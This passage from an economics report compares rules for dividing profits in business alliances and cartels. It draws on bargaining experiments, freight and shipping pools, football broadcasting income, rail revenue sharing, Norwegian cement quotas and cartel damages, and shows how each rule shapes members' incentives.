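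The video game setting may have encouraged equal splits. One worker said that players in such games usually share their loot evenly, whatever each contributed. D'Eon and Larson suggest that a story about companies negotiating a merger might produce more calculated answers, but they did not test such a story.

### Bargaining for their own money

Participants who bargain for themselves can refuse a division, as firms can. According to d'Eon and Larson, players in some of the earliest experiments, which Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering published in 1954, often split equally, and strong players rarely used their position.

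In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), 144 students in Zurich bargained in groups of three. Each group had five minutes, an open chat, and a screen for making and accepting proposals. In three of the four versions, a group had one big player and two interchangeable small players, who could earn nothing without the big one. All three together could earn 100 points, while the big player and one small player could earn 10, 30 or 90, depending on the version.

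| Value of the big player with one small player | Big player's Shapley value | Big player's nucleolus | What the big player received on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| 30 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| 90 | 63.3 | 90.0 | 40.7 |

Equal splits were the most common result in every version. In 12 rounds, the students gave up one of the 100 points so that each got exactly 33.

All three players together can earn 100, and the big player can earn 90 with either small player. A stable division therefore gives each small player at most 10 and the big player at least 80. The big players received about half of that. They got more than 50 only in groups that left out one small player and so divided 90 instead of 100. Many of these deals came in the last seconds, when the excluded student had little time to make a better offer. Firms usually have weeks to respond, so competition between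 the small firms might push the big firm's share closer to 80.

The stakes were also low, so being generous cost players little. Each student's pay depended on their average over five rounds, at 0.6 Swiss francs a point, so a big player who accepted 41 points instead of 80 in one round gave up less than five francs.

In the fourth version, two players could earn all 100 points without the third. The third player still received about 20 on average, and groups gave that player something in 48 of 60 rounds. In a survey afterwards, most students agreed that no subset of players should be able to do better by leaving, although their own agreements had often broken this principle. Lu and Stancsics point out that the students may have misunderstood the question.

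The students' proposals also depended on their position. When the pair value was 10 or 30, almost all of them suggested equal splits as small players, but many asked for more when they became the big player. A firm's arguments about fairness may likewise change if its bargaining position improves.

An earlier experiment by Murnighan and Roth (1977) produced results much closer to the Shapley value. The big player could earn as much with one small player as with both, so the two lost nothing by leaving the other out. The subjects could also communicate much less freely than in Zurich, and Murnighan and Roth found that more communication reduced the big player's share. Lu and Stancsics give both differences as possible reasons for their more equal results. Firms that negotiate at length may therefore end up nearer to an equal split than the coalition values suggest.

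### Procedures designed to produce the Shapley value

Members can also bargain under rules that should lead them to the Shapley value without a trustee to calculate it. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compared two such procedures with 176 students in Osaka, who played in groups of four.

In the offer procedure, which Hart and Mas-Colell designed in 1996, a randomly chosen member proposes a complete division. If everyone accepts, they carry it out. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with its stand-alone profit and the others start again without it.

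If Uber makes the offer in Manhattan and Lyft or Via refuses, Lyft can expect 3,318.7 and Via 3,274.8 from an alliance without Uber. Uber therefore offers them those amounts and keeps 15,653.0. By the same reasoning, Uber receives 14,448.8 when Lyft makes the offer and 14,553.1 when Via does. The average of these three amounts is Uber's Shapley value, 14,884.9.

In Winter's 1994 demand procedure, members take turns naming the amount they want for joining. As soon as a coalition's profit covers its members' demands, those members can form it and leave. In theory, each member demands what it adds to the members who have yet to speak. If Uber speaks first, then Lyft and then Via, they should demand 15,653.0, 3,728.3 and 2,865.1. The firms add these same amounts when they join in the opposite order, so the average over all speaking orders is again the Shapley value.

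The two procedures worked quite differently in practice:

| | Offers | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| All four members cooperated | 61.9% of rounds | 40.1% of rounds |
| Average payments when all four cooperated | closer to an equal split | close to the Shapley value |
| Null player's average payment | positive | zero |

The demand procedure mostly failed because some members formed a smaller coalition before the fourth member had spoken. A proposer in the offer procedure can include everyone from the start, but the students seemed reluctant to offer a null player nothing. In the demand procedure, nobody had to make such an offer, and the others turned down a null player who asked for money.

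In three of the four games, proposers also claimed only 35% to 67% of the extra amount they could in theory take above their Shapley value. In the demand procedure, members who spoke first did not, on average, ask for more than their Shapley value.

The researchers ran the demand sessions in 2019 and the offer sessions in 2022, so differences between the two groups of students could explain part of the gap. But the difference in how often everyone cooperated is large, and the way the procedures work is a plausible reason for it.

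Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2021), in *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining*, compared the one-round demand procedure with versions in which members whose demands had failed could try again for a fee. The 264 students in this study include the 96 who used the demand procedure in the other comparison. All four members cooperated in about half of the rounds at best, and the second chance made no significant difference.

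Partners who want every firm to be in the alliance should start from one complete proposal instead of collecting separate demands. They should expect a more equal division than the Shapley value gives.

### Claims from the past

None of these experiments includes customers or sales, so they cannot test a market-share split directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people's claims add up to more than the money available. Gächter and Riedl (2004), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, surveyed people about which division they considered fair and observed what others agreed on when bargaining for real money.

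The people surveyed favoured dividing in proportion to the claims. The bargainers' agreements were closest to a rule called *constrained equal awards*, which gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. Suppose two partners have claims of 60 and 20, and only 50 is available. Proportional division gives them 37.5 and 12.5. Constrained equal awards gives them 30 and 20, because an equal split of 25 each would exceed the smaller partner's claim.

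The larger partner in such a dispute can therefore expect outsiders to support proportional shares, but can also expect to concede something in the negotiation. This applies to market shares only if the partners think that bringing in more customers justifies a larger share of the money. Lyft might accept that Uber brings more passengers, for example, but deny that this entitles Uber to more of a surplus that neither could produce alone.

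In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) found that claims affected opening offers, concessions and agreements even when the claims could no longer be met. A carrier whose market share has fallen from 40% to 30% may keep asking for 40% of the profit.

Gantner and Oexl (2023) found clear limits to people's respect for each other's claims, especially in groups whose members contribute unequally. People who had seen extreme results were also more likely to make extreme proposals. Partners who contribute very unequally should therefore not rely on a shared sense of fairness to settle the division each year.

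### What firms would argue about first

In the experiments at Brown, on Mechanical Turk, in Zurich and in Osaka, the researchers set the coalition values and told everyone what they were. Firms would argue about those values first, because more money can depend on them than on how to divide the profit once they are known. In Manhattan, for example, halving the baselines would cost Uber about 3,659 units under an equal split of the surplus, while the choice between that split and the Shapley value shifts only 150.8 units.

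Company directors also answer to shareholders, so they have less freedom to accept an equal split of the joint profit than the students and online workers in these experiments, who answered to nobody.

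## Which rules alliances use

Firms rarely publish the contracts that divide their profits. Freight transport is the main exception, because the European Union and the Dutch government funded trials of cooperation and wanted reports on them. The table lists agreements and proposals with public profit-sharing rules, from freight and a few other fields.

| Who divides | Members | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
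| Procter & Gamble and Tupperware | 2 | equal split of the surplus | went into operation |
| Belgian fruit and vegetable traders | 3 | surplus by pallets | began in 2012 |
| Shippers between Belgium and Spain | 4 | a "pragmatic" Shapley value | four-month trial in 2013 |
| NexTrust freight trials | 6, later 9, in the full-truck trials | savings in proportion to old costs | trials, ended in 2018 |
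| Dutch container hauliers (Boxreload) | about 40 | fixed price per kilometre | collapsed |
| Shipping pools | varies | total income by pool points | common practice |
| English Premier League | 20 | half equally, half by results and television appearances | since 1992 |
| Members of an exposed cartel | varies | Shapley value | proposal |

### Two partners and an equal split

Procter & Gamble and Tupperware combined their freight between Belgium and Greece, cut their costs by more than 15% and shared the net gain equally. Barbarino and Boute (2021), in *How to Share the Gains of Collaboration?*, give the same reason as Nalebuff for the equal split. Sergio Barbarino works at Procter & Gamble, so the account is close to first-hand, but the amounts are disguised for confidentiality.

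Many joint ventures have two parents that each own half of the company, as Sony and Ericsson did with the phone maker Sony Ericsson from 2001 to 2012. Each parent receives half of the dividends, but the joint profit may still be split unequally, because the parents can value what each of them brings and settle the difference with a single payment at the start. In the earlier example of two firms with 10 to divide, a 50/50 company would pay each firm 5, which is less than A would earn alone. If B also pays A 2, they split the surplus equally.

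Company registers show who owns a joint venture, but usually not what the parents charge it for licences, components or staff. A count of 50/50 ventures would therefore not show how many parents share the profit equally.

International construction firms that take on a project with a local partner usually divide the profit in proportion to what each invested. If they invest the same amount and so own equal shares, this gives an equal split.

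### Shipping pools

Owners of cargo ships often place their vessels in a pool, which finds customers for all of them and collects the income. Liu (2018), in *Revenue Sharing for Vessel Pooling*, describes the traditional way to divide it. Each vessel receives *pool points* for characteristics that affect its earning power, such as its capacity and speed, and for the time it spends in the pool. Its income is

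(its points / all the vessels' points) × the pool's net earnings.

Suppose a pool earns $2.5 million in 100 days and divides it in proportion to each vessel's points multiplied by its days in the pool. A vessel with 120 points that stays for the whole period has 12,000 point-days and receives $1.2 million. One with 80 points that also stays throughout has 8,000 and receives $0.8 million, and one with 100 points that joins halfway through has 5,000 and receives $0.5 million. What each vessel's customers paid affects only the total, so an owner whose ship happened to get a bad contract does not bear the loss alone.

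The pool divides its whole income, not only the surplus. This would be risky for the owners if pool points measured only a vessel's size, but they are meant to measure what it could earn. The points therefore approximate a split in proportion to stand-alone profit, which gives each owner the same amount whether the pool divides its whole income or only the surplus. If the points are accurate, nobody has to estimate a baseline for each owner.

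The accuracy of the points depends on the people who award them. Liu notes that the criteria are not always transparent and that some agreements leave much of the decision to a committee of the participants. An owner with a fuel-saving engine may have to persuade competitors to award more points for it.

Liu also objects that pool points ignore what each owner adds to the pool, and proposes the Shapley value for container ships. In Liu's model, the rental price per vessel rises with its owner's or pool's market share. If the price is proportional to that share, total income grows with the square of the number of vessels, and the Shapley value gives every owner income in proportion to its fleet, as pool points do for identical ships.

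If the price rises with market share but by less and less, the Shapley value gives the larger owner a larger share of the earnings than of the ships. Suppose two owners with 30 and 10 identical ships control the whole market, and the price is proportional to the square root of market share. They earn 40 together but would earn 26.0 and 5.0 separately. Pool points give them 30 and 10, while the Shapley value gives them 30.5 and 9.5.

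The gap between the market-share split and the Shapley value is small because the two rules agree at both extremes, when pooling has no effect on the price and when the price rises in full proportion to market share. For two owners and a price that follows a power of market share between those extremes, the gap never exceeds about 1.3% of the pool's income. A dispute over one ship's points could easily move as much money. The gains in the model also come from charging customers more, which a competition authority might not allow.

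### Pallets, flights and base years

The three Belgian fruit traders chose to divide their savings by number of pallets because the rule is simple and transparent, according to Defryn and colleagues. The auction where they buy their produce acts as the neutral party. It records what the traders save by sharing a truck, holds the money and pays it out periodically. The trucking company charges by the pallet, so the auction already has the figures it needs.

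The traders' choice favoured trader A, which ships the most, over trader C. Over the eight weeks that Defryn and colleagues studied, the Shapley value would have paid C €494 instead of €193, with the whole difference coming from A's share. The traders did not give size as a reason for their choice, but the largest member is more likely to accept a rule that pays it well.

Airlines that run a route jointly often pool the revenue from it, so that neither cares which of them carries the passenger. KLM and Northwest Airlines, which built an early transatlantic venture of this kind in the 1990s, shared its profits equally. Other ventures divide revenue according to how it has changed since a base year. Suppose airline A earned 600 on the route in the base year and B earned 400, and they agree to share any growth 60 to 40. If A now earns 660 and B earns 490, revenue has grown by 150. A is due 690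 and B 460, so B pays A 30.

This arrangement uses base-year revenue in place of stand-alone profit, and revenue growth in place of the surplus. These are rough substitutes, because the route might have grown without the venture and revenue does not include the cost of extra flights. But both airlines can read the figures from their accounts. The percentages are hard to check because airlines usually ask regulators to keep them confidential.

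### A price for each exchange

Companies that exchange work can avoid dividing a total profit by agreeing on a price for the jobs they do for each other. *Collaborative Business Modelling* (Oukes, van Adrichem and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes two such agreements.

Boxreload was a scheme for Dutch hauliers that carry containers to and from the ports of Rotterdam and Antwerp. Software compared their schedules and suggested trips that one company could take over from another, so that fewer trucks drove empty. The haulier that gave up a trip paid the one that took it over a fixed amount per kilometre. The companies did not jointly set customer prices, a practice that could have broken competition law.

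Suppose A has to take a container 100 kilometres inland and B has to bring one back along the same road. Each truck costs €1 a kilometre and drives one way empty, so the two round trips cost €400. If A carries both containers, the total is €200. At a tariff of €1 per kilometre, B pays A €100, and each company is €100 better off. At €1.20, A gains €120 and B €80. If A must drive 30 extra kilometres to pick up B's container, A gains €70 and B €100 at the €1 tariff.

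So the tariff is an implicit sharing rule. It splits the saving on each trip equally only if the cost per kilometre is right and nobody has to make a detour. Its advantage is that no company has to reveal its old costs and no trustee has to estimate coalition values, even with 40 members. Over many trips, the detours may even out between companies with similar customers.

Oukes and colleagues blame Boxreload's collapse on its lack of formal agreements. Members had no binding rules against undesirable behaviour, and some began to submit only the trips they could not use themselves. OCT and BTT, two owners of inland terminals in the south of the Netherlands, had better results with pooled barges. They serve different areas, trust each other and want to win freight from road transport. They also planned to share trucks, but had not yet settled the details.

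### Football clubs and a mixed formula

The English Premier League has used a mixed formula for its domestic broadcasting income since it began in 1992. The clubs divide half equally, a quarter by final league position and a quarter by how often their matches are on television.

With 20 clubs, the quarter for league position has 210 parts. The champion receives 20 of them, the runner-up 19, and so on down to one for the bottom club. The champion therefore receives 2.38% of all domestic income for its position and 2.5% from the equal half, while the bottom club receives 0.12% and 2.5%. Before the television payments, the champion gets 1.9 times as much as the bottom club. If the clubs divided all domestic income by league position in this way, the champion would get 20 times as much.

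Dividing half the money equally is easier to justify in a league than in most alliances, because a team cannot play without an opponent, so even the least popular club contributes to every match it appears in. Some clubs draw larger audiences than others, and the formula uses broadcasters' choice of matches to measure this, so no one has to estimate what the league would earn without a particular club.

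Premier League clubs used to divide the income from overseas broadcasters equally. In 2018, after the largest clubs had pressed for a bigger share, the league's clubs agreed to keep dividing the existing amount equally and to divide later increases by league position. They also capped the total payments to the highest-paid club at 1.8 times those to the lowest-paid. A change in the rules needs the votes of 14 of the 20 clubs, so the six largest could not impose one, and the smaller clubs could block any change that left them worse off. The clubs applied the new rule only to growth, much as the airlines do with a base year.

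### The Shapley value in freight trials

CO3, a European project that promoted cooperation between shippers from 2011 to 2014, recommended the Shapley value. ArgusI, a consultancy that had to defend the result to its clients, had already supported the rule in 2010 because it satisfies full distribution, symmetry, strong monotonicity and a version of the null player axiom.

In one of the project's trials, Baxter (healthcare), Colruyt (retail), Eternit (building materials) and Ontex (consumer goods) combined full truckloads between Belgium and north-western Spain. Jacobs, Vercammen and Verstrepen, who all worked for the trustee, TRI-VIZOR, describe the trial in *Creation of an Orchestrated Intermodal Partnership Between Multiple Shippers* (2013). TRI-VIZOR began preparing in September 2011, and the trial ran from January to April 2013. The partners moved more than 60 truckloads, mostly by sea,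 and cut carbon emissions by more than 30%.

The trial shared gains and costs using what Jacobs and colleagues call a pragmatic form of the Shapley value. They do not give the formula in their published summary, but they say the rule helped make the partnership stable.

However, the partners had no financial gain to share, because costs rose by about 3%. Volumes had dropped just before the start, and the shippers' addresses in Spain were too far apart. ArgusI's formula would help little here, since it assigns a value of zero to any group that loses money. If every smaller group would also have lost money, each shipper's Shapley value would be zero, and the formula could not be used to divide the extra 3%. A trustee would have to apply the Shapley value to the costs themselves.

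The trial shows that four companies will accept the Shapley value for a few months when they trust the trustee and little money is at stake. It can't show whether they would still accept it after a year in which one of them received much less than it expected.

### From the Shapley value to a simpler rule

NexTrust, the much larger project that followed CO3, kept CO3's trustees and its way of finding partners. But its trials used a simpler sharing rule, the "linear allocation rule", which Van Steendam presented in a 2017 talk, *Gain sharing under sustainable trusted collaborative supply chain networks*. It divides the savings in proportion to the companies' old costs, so every company saves the same percentage.

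*A better way to share the gains of collaborative shipping* (Boute and Van Steendam, 2018) describes the method tested in the pilots as fair, transparent and "not overly complex". Barbarino and Boute object that the Shapley value requires a separate tender for every group that could form, because shippers don't know what a logistics company would charge a group until it makes an offer. Four shippers can form 11 groups of two or more, and ten shippers can form 1,013. Only the tender for the full alliance would lead to a contract, so logistics companies would have little reason to prepare careful offers for the others.

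NexTrust lists nine collaborations in the first phase of its full-truck trials, and all of them are pairs, such as Mondelez with Unilever and Panasonic with Beiersdorf. A pair has no smaller groups whose savings need estimating, so the partners could have used the Shapley value by splitting each saving equally. Missing data therefore can't be the only reason they chose the linear rule. Equal percentages may be easier to explain to a manager whose performance is measured against last year's transport bill. Researchers proposed the same rule for sharing the credit for lower emissions.

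In 2016 and 2017, the trials organised 21,480 shipments from six companies into 61 round trips. The next phase covered about 100,000 shipments from nine companies. According to Cruijssen, NexTrust had a budget of €18 million, nine times that of CO3, and several pilots succeeded for a time, but the industry did not take up the idea as the project had promised.

Alliances that find the linear rule too crude and the Shapley value too demanding can use the *alternative cost avoided method*, which Defryn and colleagues tested on the fruit traders. It gives each member a share of the surplus in proportion to how much of it would be lost if that member left. In Manhattan, the alliance would lose 1,787.9 units without Uber, 1,439.9 without Lyft and 1,231.3 without Via.

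| Gain from cooperating | Uber | Lyft | Via |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative cost avoided method | 1,045.4 | 841.9 | 719.9 |
| Shapley value | 1,019.8 | 845.8 | 741.5 |

The results for the traders are just as close, at €684, €898 and €485, against €684, €890 and €494 under the Shapley value. This is not very surprising, because with three members both methods use all seven coalition values. With ten members, the method needs 21 values instead of 1,023 and leaves out the values of all groups of two to eight. Cruijssen recommends methods of this type for alliances whose members change often, and the Shapley value for small, close groups.

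### Dividing the damages of a cartel

The Shapley value may have better prospects in court. When firms form a cartel and raise their prices, European law lets a customer sue any one of them for its entire loss. The firm that pays can then recover part of the money from the others, according to their "relative responsibility" for the harm. The 2014 European directive lets each country decide how to measure this responsibility, and mentions turnover, market share and role in the cartel as possible criteria. In US federal antitrust cases, the firm that pays has no right to recover money from the others.

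Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, propose using the Shapley value to divide the damages. The value of a coalition is the damage that would have occurred if only its members had formed the cartel and the other firms had set prices in their own interest. A single firm cannot form a cartel, so a coalition of one firm has a value of zero.

In an example with three firms, products 1 and 2 are close substitutes and product 3 is more distinct. The cartel raises the price of product 1 from 44.7 to 82.2, so a customer who bought ten units from firm 1 overpaid by 375.

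The price of product 1 in each smaller cartel follows from the example's cost and demand figures, if every outsider chooses its own most profitable price. Firms 1 and 2 could have raised it by 28.2 without firm 3. Firms 1 and 3 would have raised it by only 1.7, because customers could still switch to firm 2. A cartel of firms 2 and 3 would have raised it by 0.7. All three together raised it by 37.5. Firm 3's Shapley value is

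(1.7 + 0.7)/6 + (37.5 − 28.2)/3 = 3.5,

or 9.3% of the overcharge. The table compares this with simpler ways to divide the damages.

| Basis | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Revenue during the cartel | 18.9% | 46.0% | 35.1% |
| Units sold during the cartel | 14.8% | 38.3% | 47.0% |
| Shapley value, customers of firm 1 | 46.0% | 44.7% | 9.3% |
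| Shapley value, customers of firm 3 | 35.5% | 37.2% | 27.3% |
| Shapley value, all customers | 42.7% | 43.6% | 13.6% |

Firm 3 would pay 35 of the customer's 375 in damages under the Shapley value, 132 under a split by revenue and 176 under a split by units sold. It sells the most, but the price of product 1 would have risen by three quarters as much without firm 3. Firm 3 is the least responsible even for the damage to its own customers, because the high prices of the other two products let it charge more.

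Napel and Welter also reject a division based on profit, because a firm can benefit from harm it did not cause. For example, a firm outside the cartel may profit from the higher prices without having done anything wrong.

Several objections to using the Shapley value in business alliances matter less when a court divides a cartel's liability among its members. Nobody can leave a cartel that the authorities have already broken up, so the division need not be stable. It happens only once, and the sums can be large enough to justify paying an expert. The Shapley value assigns nothing to a null player, which here is a firm that had no effect on prices, and few judges would want to charge such a firm anything. The coalition values would still be disputed, since lawyers for firm 3 would argue that firms 1 and 2 could have run the cartel alone, and lawyers for the other two would say that it would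 have collapsed without firm 3.

### What managers worry about

Researchers have proposed far more rules than companies use. Cruijssen cites a 2016 review by Guajardo and Rönnqvist that found more than 40 methods in 55 papers on shared transport. He writes that companies mostly divide savings in proportion to one indicator of size or contribution. Defryn and colleagues say the same, and suggest that theoretical methods are harder to understand and need more calculations and data. Neither source bases its claim about companies on a count of contracts, and Cruijssen adds that most papers test cooperation on a computer rather than in a business.

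In Cruijssen's survey, 155 Flemish logistics companies rated nine obstacles to cooperation. They gave the highest score, 4.11 out of 5, to the statement that a fair allocation of the benefits is essential. They also tended to agree that smaller partners may lose customers or be pushed out of the market (3.95) and that the larger players will always benefit most (3.60).

Trust and information ranked first in other surveys. In a 2010 survey by the business-information company Eye for Transport, the most important obstacle was fear of sharing information with competitors. Thirty-two senior logistics managers in Australia were asked in a 2016 survey for the three factors most critical to success. Factors such as personal skills and building relationships received 148 points, compared with 34 for factors to do with mutual benefits.

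These surveys covered obstacles and success factors, not which rule the companies had chosen or whether they regretted it. But they suggest why a trustee might prefer a rule that everyone can check. If managers fear that the larger partner will always win, a complicated calculation by someone else will not reassure them, even if it would pay the smaller partner more. For trader C, for example, the Shapley value would have paid two and a half times as much as the pallet rule.

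Some projects fail before the sharing rule matters. Three logistics companies operating in the Netherlands, Kuehne Nagel, Nabuurs and Bakker, tested planning their trips jointly and found that it would save almost €1.3 million a year, for a one-time investment of about €800,000. According to Cruijssen, worries about competition law were a major reason they did not go ahead.

### What decides the choice

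The number of members matters most for the Shapley value. Two partners can split the surplus equally, which requires only their own baselines. Three or four partners with a model and a trustee to run it can estimate what every subgroup could earn. In the documented cases with many members, the parties use a price, a sharing key or points, and none of them calculates subgroup earnings.

Alliances whose members differ in size tend not to split the total equally. They either divide it by a formula that reflects size or let members keep their baseline profits and divide only the gain. The Premier League can divide half of its income equally because clubs cannot easily earn much outside it and smaller clubs have the same votes as larger ones. In a shipping pool, by contrast, an owner with 30 ships can take them elsewhere.

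Members also choose rules based on what they can already measure. The auction counts pallets for the trucking bill, and airlines report revenue in their accounts. A figure already needed for another purpose takes little extra work to collect and is harder to falsify than one produced only to divide the profit. This probably explains more of the difference between theory and practice than disagreement about fairness does.

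An alliance can choose from more rules when a neutral party or neutral software calculates the shares, because members can then use figures they would not show each other. In another CO3 trial, PepsiCo and Nestlé shared deliveries of chilled food in Belgium. The logistics company applied the agreed division in its invoices, which the trustee checked periodically. The competitors never saw each other's costs. Boxreload had neutral software but nobody with the authority to act on its results.

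How long the partners expect to stay together matters too. Barbarino and Boute give the example of three friends sharing a car with a fourth, who would otherwise have driven alone. Friends would split the €100 cost of the car equally, although this saves the fourth €75 and the others only €8.30 each, because the difference may even out over later trips. Companies have no guarantee that they will work together again, so they need a division that is acceptable now. In a long agreement, it is hard to keep coalition values current. Cruijssen notes that collecting and harmonising the companies' data takes weeks or months, and that the situation has usually changed by then. Coalition values calculated at the start of a five-year contract would be badly out of date by the end, while a pallet count or a pool's point-days update automatically.

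New software may remove some of these limits. TNO is developing a planning system with six hauliers that took part in Boxreload. The system matches their trips through encrypted calculations, so no central party needs to see the data. It is also meant to include a fair division of the proceeds. At the end of 2025, the hauliers were still working out the sharing rules to go with it.

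## How each rule changes members' behaviour, and what to write into the contract

Every sharing rule ties a firm's income to certain figures, such as customers, capacity or past profit. Once the contract is in force, members can often raise their own figures without earning the alliance anything, so a rule that looked fair at signing can start to cost the partners money.

### Trains timed to leave just before a rival's

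Many British rail tickets are valid on the trains of several companies. In 2015 such tickets brought in 37.5% of ticket revenue, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Competition in passenger rail services in Great Britain* (2015). The companies divide this money with a computer system called ORCATS, which uses factors such as journey time to estimate how many passengers chose each operator. According to an industry description quoted in Intermodal's thread on a rail forum, nobody records which train passengers took, so the model assumes they prefer faster and more frequent services.

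Suppose operators A and B each run one train an hour at the same speed, A on the hour and B at half past. Passengers arrive at random and take the next train, so the model gives each operator half the money. If B moves its train to five minutes before the hour, it collects everyone who arrives in the 55 minutes before it leaves, and its share rises to 92%. B has added no trains and attracted no new passengers, and the average wait has risen from 15 minutes to about 25.

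Adding trains has a similar effect. If a route earns £60,000 a day and the model splits revenue only by the number of trains, A would receive £40,000 for its six trains and B £20,000 for its three. B could spend £6,000 on three more trains, carry no extra passengers, and still raise its share to £30,000. B would be £4,000 better off and A £10,000 worse off.

The competition authority warns of trains scheduled slightly ahead of a competitor's, but it does not measure how often operators did this. The problem is also limited, because passengers on long routes buy more tickets that are valid with only one company, and the model does not apply to those tickets. Over 60% of journeys with Grand Central, a small company that runs without a government contract, were made on such tickets in 2013–14.

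The rail regulator also restrains such entrants. It normally approves their trains only if they generate at least 30p of new revenue for every £1 they take from existing operators. B's three extra trains would fail this test. The test can also keep out services that passengers would like. It was a key reason the regulator refused a fairly large new service on the West Coast main line in December 2014.

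The authority suggests smart tickets that record each journey, so that revenue goes to the operators that carried the passengers. Public ownership also removes much of the motive, because an operator gains little by taking money from a company with the same owner. According to Freeths' *Rail open access and freight* (2026), the remaining government-contracted operators are due to move into public ownership by October 2027. Private companies running outside those contracts will still compete with them.

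### Cement plants built for the quota

Norway's legal cement cartel sold all its members' cement through a joint office from the 1920s. The office decided how much to sell in Norway and divided those sales among the firms in proportion to their capacity. Firms exported the rest at the much lower world price. The cartel did not limit how much capacity a member could build.

Röller and Steen (2005), in *On the Workings of a Cartel*, work out what this did to investment. One more tonne of capacity raises a firm's sales in Norway by

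(1 − s) × Q_D / Q tonnes,

where s is the firm's share of capacity, Q_D the cartel's total sales in Norway and Q its total production. Take a firm with a third of the capacity in a cartel that sells two thirds of its output at home, at 500 a tonne, and exports the rest at 250. An extra tonne moves 0.44 tonnes of the firm's output from the export market to the home market, which is worth 111. Adding the 250 that the tonne itself earns abroad, the firm receives 361. It will build the capacity if a tonne costs 350 to produce, although the cartel as a whole earns only 250 from it.

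The members behaved much as this formula predicts. From 1955 to 1968 production rose by 150%, while Norwegian consumption rose by only 50%. By 1968 the firms were exporting 828,000 tonnes a year, almost as much as their total production in 1955. The timing also fits, since the firms needed government permission to expand until the mid-1950s.

Röller and Steen argue against two other explanations for the overbuilding. One is that the firms overestimated demand, but in 1957 one of them forecast Norwegian consumption of 1.35 million tonnes for 1967, close to the actual 1.358 million. The other is that they wanted to deter new competitors. In that case cement makers elsewhere in Europe should have expanded at the same time, but they did so much later. Steen and Sørgard, in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market*, also conclude that the firms overbuilt to get larger quotas.

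Over the 14 years, the firms earned 189 million kroner less, in 1985 prices, than a single company would have. Even so, Röller and Steen estimate that the cartel left its members 669 million kroner better off than open competition would have. Customers gained from the rule because the sales office compared the price of each tonne sold at home with the low price it would fetch abroad, so it sold more in Norway, and more cheaply, than a monopolist would. The loss from exports kept growing, and in 1968, when their seven-year agreement ran out, the three firms merged. The merged company closed the excess capacity during the 1970s.

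German cement firms raced to build capacity under a similar quota system in the 1920s and 1930s. Farm cooperatives that must buy whatever their members grow give those members the same incentive to expand.

### Patent pools that count patents

Companies that own patents on the same technology, such as a video format, often license them as one package through a *patent pool*. Many pools divide royalties according to the number of patents each owner contributes. Anne Layne-Farrar and Josh Lerner reported in 2011 that pools with this rule had trouble attracting owners of valuable patents.

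Suppose a pool of ten patents could earn 100. One firm owns a single patent that would earn 40 on its own, and the other nine would earn 30 without it. Dividing the income by number of patents would give the firm 10, so it would stay out, and the owners together would lose the extra 30 that pooling would have earned. If the other owners are treated as one player, the Shapley value would give the firm 55 and the others 45.

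Counting patents also gives owners a reason to protect one invention with several narrow patents, since each one earns a share. Pools usually have an independent expert check that each patent is essential to the technology. This keeps out irrelevant patents, but an essential patent of little value still counts as much as the most valuable one.

### What one more customer brings

The reward for winning a customer depends on the rule and on how often the partners update its inputs. Suppose A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 customers. Each customer is worth 10 to a firm working alone and 12 to any group of two or more firms. Together the three earn 1,200, of which 200 is surplus. The table shows what a firm receives for one more customer. That customer adds 12 to the joint profit if new to the alliance and nothing if taken from a partner.

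| Rule | New customer, figures updated every year | Partner's customer, figures updated every year | New customer, figures fixed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the joint profit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 10.7 | 10 | 4 |
| Market-share split, joint profit or surplus | 12 | 12 | A 7.2, B 3.6, C 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 11.3 | 11 | 4 |

Suppose a firm must spend 6 on advertising to win a customer who adds 12 to the joint profit before advertising costs. Under an equal split among three firms, no firm will spend the money, because it would get back only 4, although the alliance would be 6 better off. In an alliance of ten, a firm would get back 1.2, so the incentive to slacken grows with the number of members. Under a market-share split with fixed shares, A still advertises but B and C do not.

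Updating the figures restores the incentive but also encourages firms to poach each other's customers. Under a market-share split, a firm would spend up to 12 on advertising to take a partner's customer, even though the alliance would gain nothing. The Shapley value and an equal split of the surplus reward poaching almost as much if the partners update the figures annually. The partners can remove the motive completely only by splitting the joint profit equally or by using figures that nobody can change.

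A market-share split also pays members for signing up customers, however little those customers add to the joint profit. As a small-scale example of the Norwegian problem, suppose C signs up a remote customer who adds only 2 to the joint profit. C's income rises by 10.9, and A and B together lose 8.9.

Partners can reduce the drop in effort by sharing the cost of recruiting in the same proportions as the profit. With an equal split, the firm that wins the customer then pays 2 of the 6 and receives 4 of the 12, so it advertises. This works for advertising bills, which the others can check, but not for a sales team's effort. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if partners can observe only their total result, and divide all of it among themselves, no sharing rule gives every partner reason to work as hard as would be best for the group.

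### Joining, leaving and misreporting

A new member changes what the existing members receive, even if it raises the joint profit. Suppose D, with 20 customers, joins A, B and C. D would earn 200 alone, and the joint profit rises by 240.

| Rule | A | B | C | D, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the joint profit | −40 | −40 | −40 | +160 |
| Equal split of the surplus | −6.7 | −6.7 | −6.7 | +60 |
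| Market-share split, joint profit or surplus | 0 | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| Shapley value | +6.7 | −3.3 | −10 | +46.7 |

Under either equal split, A, B and C would vote against admitting D, although the four firms together would be 40 better off. Under the Shapley value, A would welcome D, while B and C would object. C in particular was useful because it gave the larger firms another firm to pool with, and D would now do that too. If D later left, these gains and losses would be reversed.

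Besides misreporting their baselines, members can invent customers. Under a market-share split of the joint profit, ten invented customers would bring A 43.6 and C 98.2, so the smallest firm has the most to gain. If the firms divide only the surplus, A would gain 7.3 and C 16.4. Firms that collect the money themselves can also hide some of it. If a firm hides 12 from a pool that three firms split equally, it gives up its own share of 4 and gains 8 overall.

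The Shapley value is less sensitive to a false stand-alone profit than an equal split of the surplus. With three members, a firm that overstates only this figure by 10 gains 3.3 under the Shapley value and 6.7 under the equal split. However, members can also distort the profit estimates for pairs of firms.

### Fixing a base year

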